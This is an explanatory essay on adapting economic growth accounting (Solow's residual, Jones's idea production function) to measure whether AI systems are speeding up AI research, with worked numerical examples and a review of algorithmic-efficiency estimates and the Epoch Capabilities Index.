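# Measuring whether AI systems are accelerating AI research

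## What is being measured, and what is growth accounting?

AI companies now use their own AI systems to write code and to help researchers design, train and debug new models. It is not yet known whether this speeds up AI progress, or by how much. Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s. They could measure the growth in national output and count workers and machines, and they wanted to know how much of the growth the workers and machines did not explain. Their method, growth accounting, splits the growth of an output into the contributions of measured inputs and a remainder.

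The companies' own statements show why such a method would help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, reports that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements could all be true. A company can have AI write most of its code without its models improving any faster than before, if writing code was never what limited progress.

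Forecasts of takeoff speed (how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it) and company safety policies both depend on how strongly AI speeds up its own development. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose policies cover risks from autonomous AI improvement. Some of those policies set thresholds for it, which are of little use if a company cannot tell when it has crossed them. One worry is that progress could outrun the people and institutions meant to oversee it. According to a public statement reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will speed up progress, but there is a real risk of systems that nobody can understand or control.

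### Recursive self-improvement, automation and acceleration

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) trace its popularity to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s, which extended a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. That definition covers nearly every technology. People use machine tools, for example, to make better machine tools. Other writers reserve the phrase for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, and still others emphasize the feedback loop and the acceleration, with or without full automation.

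Anthropic uses the strict sense, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet". Kavukcuoglu's remark makes sense only on a much looser reading, which The News International describes as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors.

Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the phrase for this reason. They instead use "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress in AI capabilities that keeps speeding up even when the number of people and the stock of computing hardware stay constant. A company could get a large one-off speedup from AI without meeting this condition.

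Automation and acceleration can also occur separately. Automation concerns who or what does the work, and acceleration is a rise in the rate of AI progress. Suppose AI agents take over all the programming at a laboratory where every project waits weeks for computer time. The laboratory has automated programming, but its progress may be no faster. Another laboratory, which uses no AI tools, speeds up by buying twice as many chips.

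In 1965, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues argue that even complete automation of research may not lead to an explosion, because each discovery may make the next one harder to find, or some scarce input may hold back everything else. They also distinguish AI's ability to do research from its adoption. Even if AI can do research as well as people at the same cost, companies may still employ people because new methods spread slowly or because regulation requires it.

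Google DeepMind's safety rules set separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* treats them as two capabilities that would probably appear together but could each raise risks alone. Its October 2026 report likewise gives a separate finding for each. It found no significant acceleration, and it found that some components of AI research "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". The faster launch schedule that the press linked to Kavukcuoglu's remark isn't enough to establish either one, because a company that releases four models a year instead of two may only be spreading the same amount of progress over more releases.

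### Four quantities that go by the name of speedup

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from quoting a figure for one quantity as if it were a figure for another.

Speed on a single task is the easiest to measure. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a primer from the research organisation RAND, cites one study in which AI assistants helped engineers write code up to twice as fast on certain tasks. In another study it cites, AI slowed experienced developers on complex, realistic tasks, even though they thought the tools had made them faster. Neither result can safely be generalised to a different task, let alone to a whole job.

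Uplift is the factor by which AI increases how much a researcher gets done in a given time. Suppose a researcher spends 40 percent of the week programming, and AI doubles the speed of that part. The same work then takes 60 percent of a week for everything else plus 20 percent for programming, so the uplift is 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25. Even if AI made programming instantaneous, the uplift would be only about 1.7. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code shipped is therefore compatible with a modest uplift, particularly if the additional code is less valuable per line than the old code.

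The next quantity is the growth of algorithmic efficiency. A developer with more efficient algorithms needs less training compute, the computation used to train a model, to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency triples, the developer needs a third as much. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple gauge, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. This fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency grew roughly 2.5 times a year. Other estimates they collect for pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns from a mass of text, range from 1.5 to 3 times a year. The lowest is for small scale, and the estimate for the largest scale is 2.5. For the whole process of building a model, one estimate is 3.5 times a year and another is 10.

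That spread between existing estimates of the same quantity is a reason for caution, because it is nearly as large as the change that a doubling of pace would cause. Doubling the pace of a 3.5-fold yearly gain would fit two such gains into one year, for a total gain of about 12-fold.

The effect of a researcher's uplift on algorithmic efficiency depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If, for illustration, the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to researchers' work were 0.4, an uplift of 1.25 would make that progress about 9 percent faster. The rest of the gain would be lost while researchers waited for other inputs, such as computer time for experiments.

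The last quantity is the growth of capabilities, meaning what the models can do. A common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Capabilities rise with both training compute and better algorithms, and the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency is called effective compute. If a company uses 4 times as much training compute as the year before and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold. If it uses 6 times as much the next year, with the same gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 18-fold. Its models may well improve faster, but because the company bought more chips rather than because its research sped up. It is just as possible for research to speed up while effective compute grows more slowly. If algorithms become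 4 times as efficient but training compute only doubles, effective compute grows 8-fold.

### Solow's residual

This last difficulty, telling faster research apart from more hardware, is the kind that growth accounting addresses. Its standard form comes from a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow. Solow started from a production function, a rule that gives the output an economy can produce from its capital (machines, buildings and the like) and its labour, together with a term for technology that can shift the whole rule upwards. In terms of growth rates it becomes:

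growth of output = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + residual

The shares are each input's share of national income. They stand in for elasticities, which nobody can observe directly. This substitution assumes that markets are competitive, so firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, and that returns to scale are constant, so doubling every input doubles output. Under these assumptions, if labour receives 70 percent of income, one percent more labour raises output by 0.7 percent. The residual, also called total factor productivity (TFP), is the output growth that the inputs don't account for.

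Here is the calculation for an invented economy whose output grows by 5 percent in a year:

| | Growth | Share of income | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6% | 0.3 | 1.8 points |
| Labour | 2% | 0.7 | 1.4 points |
| Residual (TFP) | | | 1.8 points |
| Output | 5% | | 5.0 points |

The 1.8 points in the residual row are what remains after subtracting the inputs' contribution of 3.2 points from output growth of 5.0 percent, so they are not a direct measurement of technical progress. If statisticians later discovered machines they had overlooked and revised capital growth to 8 percent, capital's contribution would rise to 2.4 points. The residual would fall to 1.2, removing a third of the apparent technical progress even though the economy itself had not changed.

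When economists first did this with real data, they found a very large residual. Solow attributed seven-eighths of the rise in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949 to technical change. Abramovitz's *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (1956) compared the decade 1869–78 with 1944–53 and found that output per head had roughly quadrupled. Hours worked per head had fallen slightly and capital per head had tripled. Combined, these inputs had risen by only about 14 percent per head, so output per unit of input had risen by about 250 percent. Weighting the inputs by their importance in the 1870s raised the first figure to 44 percent and lowered the second to 175 percent, but the residual was still large.

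Abramovitz called the result "some sort of measure of our ignorance", since economists knew little about what causes productivity to rise, and the phrase stuck. The residual includes the effect of technology, but also every error in measuring output or inputs and the effect of every input that the statisticians left out. Abramovitz named several omissions: education, health, research, and a shift of the workforce towards the most productive ages. Counting them would have raised the measured growth of inputs and lowered the residual, though Abramovitz still expected "a huge area" to remain unexplained. Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, recalls that the pioneers knew such large residuals were an embarrassment but still attributed them to technical change and better efficiency.

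The assumptions behind the shares are also a problem. If they hold, a shift in demand for an industry's product should not change its residual. The economist Robert Hall tested this prediction and found that it fails in many industries, most likely because of increasing returns and market power. Frontier AI seems unlikely to be an exception, since it has only a handful of developers and very few suppliers of advanced chips.

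Economists still use the method despite these limitations. Hulten (2000), in *Total Factor Productivity*, grants that there is "ample scope for measurement error" but defends the residual as a simple and consistent way to organise data on growth. Sytsma, for example, compares US productivity growth since 2023 with the 2010s and finds that the contribution of capital per worker rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year and that of labour quality from 0.2 to 0.4 points, while TFP improved only modestly. The comparison cannot establish causes, but it shows that most of the pickup came with heavier investment. Someone looking only at output per hour could easily have mistaken the pickup for a burst of innovation.

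For AI, the question is whether the pace of research has changed, which is harder to answer than how large the residual is. Measurement bias matters mainly if it changes over time, because a growing bias can look like acceleration. Abramovitz faced this problem in asking whether American growth had slowed. Families had been buying more of what they once made at home, which inflated the growth of measured output, but nobody knew whether that shift was faster in the late nineteenth century or in the second quarter of the twentieth. With that caution, Abramovitz concluded that any slowdown in output per head came from slower growth of labour and capital, and that productivity had risen at a fairly steady rate throughout.

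A growth account of AI research would replace national output with algorithmic efficiency, and labour and capital with researchers and computation. One input would be internal inference compute, the computation a company uses to run AI systems that do research in-house. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on how much companies spend on it and how fast it grows, and found none. An account made today must therefore leave out the input through which AI does research, and that input's contribution will appear in the residual.

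## How would a speedup appear in a growth account of AI research?

A growth account of AI research needs two subtractions. The first estimates algorithmic efficiency, which nobody can observe directly, from what the models can do. In the usual method, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, an analyst takes the growth in capabilities, subtracts the part that larger training runs would have produced with unchanged algorithms, and attributes the rest to better algorithms. In the simplest version, capabilities equal algorithmic efficiency times training compute, so efficiency is capabilities divided by training compute. Economists calculate TFP in much the same way.

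The growth of algorithmic efficiency is the output to explain. The analyst subtracts the part that comes from more research effort, and what is left is the research residual. Research effort is an index that combines researchers, internal inference compute and experimental compute, which is the compute a company uses to try out ideas rather than to do the final training of a released model. If the residual is positive, algorithms improved faster than the growth of the inputs would predict, possibly because research has become more productive.

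Any error in the estimate of algorithmic efficiency carries over into the research residual. Suppose, as before, that a company's training compute grows 4-fold in a year and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so its effective compute grows 12-fold. If an outside analyst correctly infers the 12-fold figure from benchmark scores but believes that training compute only tripled, the analyst will conclude that efficiency rose 4-fold. The company's headcount and research computing don't explain so large a gain, so the account will show a rise in research productivity that never happened.

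An analyst with the right data can also go wrong by using the wrong model. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale, which means that some improvements help only in large training runs. In their extreme example, better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. When there isn't, capabilities depend only on the square of training compute. An analyst who still divides capabilities by training compute will then get training compute back, and will report chip purchases as algorithmic progress.

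### The equations

The account also has to specify how much progress a given amount of effort should produce. For this, economists use an idea production function, and the standard one comes from Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, it is:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes returns to research effort at a given moment. If it is below one, doubling effort less than doubles the pace, for example because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how accumulated discoveries affect the difficulty of later ones. If it is positive, each gain makes the next one harder, so the same effort produces slower and slower growth. θ (theta) covers everything else that affects research productivity. Jones was responding to earlier models that predicted a larger research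 workforce would permanently raise growth, which did not fit the record of industrialised economies.

Research effort has no natural unit, so the account uses its growth rate. Each input counts according to its elasticity:

growth of effort = sum over all inputs of (elasticity × growth of the input)

Solow used income shares in place of elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues instead use each input's share of research spending, on the assumption that companies minimise their costs. Such a company moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each one buys the same amount of research effort, since otherwise it could get the same research for less.

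Suppose researchers account for 30 percent of the budget. Hiring one percent more of them costs 0.3 percent of the budget. With constant returns to scale, spending 0.3 percent more on every input would raise effort by 0.3 percent. Spending all the extra money on researchers has the same effect, because the last dollar adds the same effort whichever input it buys. The elasticity of effort with respect to researchers is therefore 0.3, which is their cost share.

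Assuming constant returns is harmless here because the analyst defines the index of research effort, and λ accounts for any failure of doubled inputs to double the pace of discovery. Assuming cost minimisation is more restrictive, but still weaker than what Solow needed, because even a monopolist has reason to minimise costs. It requires that the company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. If chips are scarce, an extra unit of computation may be worth far more to the company than it costs, in which case the cost share will understate how much computation matters. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares are informative even when companies choose imperfectly, because they reflect what the company believes each input is worth.

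The next step is to take logarithms of Jones's function and follow it through time. This gives an equation for the pace of progress, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. If θ is constant:

proportional change in the pace = (λ × growth of effort) − (β × growth of efficiency)

Growing effort pushes the pace up, and accumulating discoveries push it down. When the two cancel out the pace is constant, and economists say that research is on a balanced growth path. In that case:

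growth of efficiency ÷ growth of effort = λ ÷ β

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. With a return of one, a company that triples its research effort every year will also triple its algorithmic efficiency every year. On a steady path, an analyst can therefore find the return from these two growth rates alone, without knowing λ or β separately.

### A worked example

In the invented example below, a company doubles its research staff, triples its experimental compute and runs ten times as much internal inference as the year before. The example uses log growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so doubling is about 0.7, tripling is about 1.1 and a tenfold rise is about 2.3. The last two columns show what an analyst would calculate without data on internal inference, after rescaling the shares for staff and experimental compute so that they add up to one.

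| Input | Growth | Share of spending | Contribution | Share without inference | Contribution without inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Experimental compute | 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Internal inference | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.23 | | |
| Research effort (rounded) | | | 1.10 | | 0.97 |

Suppose the company's algorithmic efficiency grows by 1.5 in log terms, or about 4.5-fold, and the return to research is one. The full account then attributes 1.10 of that growth to research effort and leaves a residual of 0.40. Omitting inference raises the residual to 0.53. The increase is only 0.13, although inference contributed 0.23, because the rescaling shifts the weight of inference to the other two inputs.

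Both accounts describe the same company, but the second includes part of the contribution from the company's AI systems in the residual, where it looks like a rise in research productivity.

Counting only inference compute misses improvements in the models, which let them do more research with the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying inference compute by capability raised to a power γ (gamma). If capability is the exponential of a model's ECI score, earlier work on trading training compute against inference compute implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. If γ is 0.2 and the company's models gain 10 ECI points over the year, its AI labour grows at 4.3 instead of 2.3. With a cost share of 0.1, this adds 0.20 to the growth of effort and reduces the residual from 0.40 to 0.20.

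*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI's capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does with a given amount of computation. Research effort is high only when both are high. If AI supplies more labour than people do, widening the range of tasks it can do raises research capacity, up to a limit, even when the amounts of AI and human labour stay fixed. A growth account that counts only people and chips would put this gain in the residual.

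Experimental compute is also hard to define. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) measures it, in one version of its model, as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. This is research compute divided by the training compute of a frontier model, on the reasoning that larger models need larger experiments. If the example company's training runs also triple in size, the number of such experiments does not grow. The contribution of 0.66 disappears, effort grows at only 0.44, and the residual is 1.06. An analyst who adopted this definition would also have to re-estimate the return to research, since a return calculated from one measure of effort does not carry over to another.

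An account's forecasts also depend on which research inputs it includes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects the growth of AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. In the paper's main model, experimental compute is the only research input, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. When the model also includes human researchers, the estimated reduction in time horizon growth is about 45 percent.

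The size of the residual alone cannot show whether AI sped up the research. In the example, the residual has ranged from 0.20 to 1.06 for the same company in the same year. It could also come from something other than AI, such as a lucky discovery, better management or a technique that a rival published. And an account that counted every contribution of AI as an input might leave no residual, even if AI had greatly sped up the research.

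### When the pace is changing

The example assumed that research effort and efficiency grow at steady rates. If AI is speeding up research, those rates are changing, and the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth no longer gives the return to research. Suppose λ and β are both one, and the growth rate of research effort suddenly doubles from 1.1 to 2.2. Efficiency keeps growing at 1.1 for a while, because its growth rate depends on the level of effort, which takes time to build up. The ratio drops from 1 to 0.5, and an analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the return to research had halved.

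A one-off gain, by contrast, speeds up progress only temporarily. If AI tools give research effort a single, lasting increase of 25 percent, the pace jumps from 1.1 to nearly 1.4, then falls as further discoveries become harder. It is about 1.2 after a year and eventually returns to 1.1, leaving algorithms 25 percent more efficient than they would otherwise have been.

Temporary boosts can be hard to see in the data. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, notes that rising research intensity and education should have raised American growth for a time. Yet income per head appears to have fluctuated around a steady trend for more than a century.

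To measure a change in research productivity while the pace itself is moving, the account needs the full equation, with θ free to grow:

growth of θ = proportional change in the pace + (β × growth of efficiency) − (λ × growth of effort)

If the same company's effort grows at 1.10 and its efficiency at 1.5, but efficiency grew at only 1.1 the year before, the growth rate of efficiency has risen by about 0.31 in log terms. If λ and β are both one, θ grew by roughly 0.71, compared with 0.40 from the steady-path calculation. If both are 0.5, the return is still one, but θ grew by about 0.51, compared with 0.20 from the steady-path calculation. The steady-path figure is too low by 0.31 in both cases because it leaves out the rise in efficiency's growth rate.

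Cunningham and colleagues consider the steady path a reasonable benchmark for the past, because algorithmic progress has been smooth. They do not expect it to hold if AI starts to accelerate its own development. An analyst would then need to estimate λ and β separately, which economists have found much harder than estimating their ratio.

### Earlier estimates of the return to research

*Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to apply growth accounting to research. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the number of researchers working on it. In nearly every field it examines, research effort had risen greatly and research productivity had fallen. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

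Their research productivity differs from θ because it includes the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which Jones's function assigns to β, so it falls even on a steady path. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year for computer chips and by 5.3 percent for the whole American economy. Chip research still had the higher return, because β was only 0.2 for chips, against 3.4 for the economy. With λ set to one, as they assumed, the return to research was about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. Productivity in chip research fell quickly because companies were expanding the research so fast.

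The size of the fall depended on whose research they counted. Between 1971 and 2014, productivity fell by a factor of 8 with a narrow measure of semiconductor research, 26 with a broad one, and 347 with Intel's spending alone. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its own growth is a poor measure of the growth in the effort behind better chips. The same problem would arise in an account of a young AI company that has grown quickly while drawing on research done elsewhere.

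Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort would also need to change for AI. They divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. But AI companies spend heavily on computation, which gets cheaper quickly while wages do not, so dividing their spending by wages would understate the growth of effort. According to Cunningham and colleagues, spending should instead be divided by an index of the prices of all research inputs, weighted by spending on each.

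Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested how much such data can establish. They fitted versions of Jones's function that allow for random variation to the American data and to several kinds of software, and compared the results with the simple ratio of growth rates:

| Field | Estimated return | Uncertainty | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is positive | 0.27 |
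| Stockfish chess engine | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The apparent precision of the American estimate depends on assuming that research affects productivity. The data alone were too weak to rule out that the measured research input had no effect. Research effort and productivity had both risen so smoothly that their correlation was 0.974, and 67 years of data were worth only about 3 independent observations for separating λ from β. AI research could easily have the same problem, since staff, computing and efficiency have all grown quickly together over just a few years.

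The data were better for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues converted about 250 measurements of its playing strength into gains in software efficiency. Their input was the number of tests that developers ran each day on a shared platform, which is closer to experimental compute than to a headcount. They found statistically significant evidence that more testing led to faster progress. They were also able to estimate the exponents separately, at 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β.

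The simple ratio for Stockfish was nearly three times too high by comparison. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, which gives a ratio of 2.4. But with the fitted exponents, the full equation implies that the pace of efficiency growth was falling by about 17 percent a year, apart from random jumps such as the one in 2020, when the program began using a neural network to evaluate positions. Dividing one growth rate by the other assumes that the growth in testing was enough to sustain the fast progress of those years.

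For each of the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of improvement, and they measured input by the number of people publishing papers in the field. They combined these data with deliberately vague starting assumptions, which is why the ranges are so wide. They warn that defining the field differently would change the results. Even for chess, they could not rule out that causation ran partly the other way, since developers may have done more testing when the program looked ready to improve.

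Counting authors also leaves out the computers they used. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that existing estimates for AI are probably too high for this reason. They come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress credited to research may have been possible only because of the additional hardware. The paper also notes that these estimates cover only the efficiency of training models, and that the efficiency of running them may respond differently to research.

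For the invented company, uncertainty about the return affects the residual about five times as much as leaving out internal inference, which changed it by 0.13. The residual would be 0.59 with the return from chess but −0.08 with the return from computer vision, which would eliminate the apparent speedup.

Comparing two periods avoids part of this problem. If research was close to a steady path and effort grew equally fast in both periods, the return cancels out, and growth in effort cannot explain a faster rise in efficiency in the later one. The comparison requires measuring effort the same way in both periods, which internal inference again makes difficult. Companies probably used little of it for research before coding agents became common, so an account that omits it will miss more of the growth in effort in the later period.

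## How well can the output of AI research be measured?

An estimate of algorithmic efficiency starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's performance improves with more training compute. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, models built with the same methods fall roughly on a rising line. Better methods shift the line to the left because they reach the same capability with less compute. The analyst picks a level of capability and compares how much compute the old and new methods need to reach it.

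Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) explains the method this way and also sets out its weaknesses. The analyst needs each model's training compute, capability and release date, but developers often keep training compute secret, and few tests stay useful for long. With so little data, drawing a line through a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million times in a year.

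### From 3 to 10 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical model instead. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on standard collections of writing. In simplified notation, they started from this scaling law:

loss = a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. They then assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as increasing N and D by fixed percentages. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two percentages together give the growth in efficiency. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of nearly 3 each year. The 95 percent interval for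 the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly growth by a factor of 5.3 to 1.8.

This estimate covers only pretraining. It also assumes, falsely, that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, and Epoch AI quotes Ho calling the objection "potentially quite devastating".

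Whitfill's own estimate, made with two co-authors in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, is about 3.5 times a year. They isolated the effect of compute by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since the models in each family differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. Cunningham and colleagues classify the estimate as covering all of model development, because it measures capability by time horizon, which also reflects training after pretraining. Epoch AI classifies it as covering mostly pretraining, because there is hardly any public data on how much compute developers use in the later stages.

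Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also compared models within families, but measured capability with a combined benchmark score. Their equation is:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, efficiency grew each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But k varied between model families. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a yearly growth factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and 20. The factor is higher when k is lower because compute then explains less of the improvement, so more is attributed to algorithms. Including statistical error, the estimated yearly factor ranged from 1 to 50.

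Ho's 2026 figure of about 10 times a year is a best guess after a literature review, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. It is higher than the 2024 estimate mainly because it is meant to include training after pretraining. The most important recent change in that training was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On some benchmarks, early reasoning models did as well as conventional models with about 10 times as much pretraining compute. The 2024 estimate could not include this gain because its data end in 2023.

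The estimates also depend on what counts as training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. If an analyst ignores the compute that went into the larger model, the saving looks like a roughly thirtyfold gain in efficiency.

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold yearly gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of that size would imply a million-fold improvement between two models with fairly similar designs. Better training data probably accounts for much of the difference. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year in an experiment that held data and model size fixed. If developers bought the rest of the tenfold gain by spending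 more on data, that part reflects greater inputs to research, and crediting it to better ideas would overstate research productivity.

### When gains depend on scale

All these estimates treat better algorithms as equivalent to more training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without modern improvements. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but together the improvements delivered only 7.9-fold. The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

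Much of the gap is due to scale. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, has an advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, that grows with compute. In the experiments, this advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the improvements. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

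There is good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but how large they are for frontier models is much less certain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and extrapolating to 2023 means scaling up compute by a factor of about 100,000. The experiments also left out better data and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

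Scale dependence also means there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2-fold.

Scale dependence is also what lets chip purchases pass for research in the extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues. With C for capability, A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute, the example is:

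C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a company's researchers discover nothing for five years, so A stays at 100, while the company quadruples its training compute every year. An analyst who assumes that C = A × T will estimate efficiency as C divided by T:

| Year | Training compute (T) | True A | Capability (C) | Estimated efficiency (C ÷ T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 16 | 4 |
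| 2 | 16 | 100 | 256 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 100 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 100 | 25,600 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 100 | 102,400 | 100 |

For three years, the analyst reports that algorithms are improving 4-fold a year. The apparent progress stops once there is enough compute to use the existing algorithms fully. The analyst could also make the opposite mistake. If the company had kept T at 16 while its researchers raised A from 100 to 1,000, capability would have stayed at 256 and the analyst would have missed a tenfold advance.

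The error can also create a false acceleration. If the company starts to expand its training compute 6-fold a year instead of 4-fold while T is still below A, estimated efficiency speeds up by the same amount. If research effort keeps growing at the same rate, the residual rises by 0.41 in log terms, about as much as the entire 0.40 residual in the earlier worked example.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, despite this evidence, algorithms might still advance considerably without more compute. Perhaps researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only with compute they would never have, and couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.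 One difficulty, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

The reply makes fast progress on fixed hardware more plausible, but the historical estimates would still mix the effects of research and chip purchases.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

All of these methods need to measure capability over years, and single benchmarks don't stay useful that long. A test hard enough to separate today's best models gives nearly all the older ones a score of zero. The ECI avoids this problem by linking benchmarks through the models tested on more than one. The technique comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who took different exams.

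According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch uses only benchmark scores to jointly estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability near that level. For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but an increase in capability from 140 to 150 should raise a model's score from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI and only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

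The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Epoch's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

To use the index in a growth account, an analyst has to convert points into effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that capability rises 6.5 points when compute grows by one log unit (about 2.7-fold), so one point corresponds to about 17 percent more effective compute. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At 6.5 points per log unit, effective compute is growing almost 9-fold a year. If training compute is growing 4-fold a year, algorithms account for the remaining factor of about 2. But at 4 points per log unit, effective compute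 is growing 33-fold a year and algorithms account for a factor of about 8. The values of k for the Llama families differ by about the same proportion as 4 and 6.5.

The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and an index built from other benchmarks, across 118 model versions. The correlation does not rule out faults that all benchmarks share.

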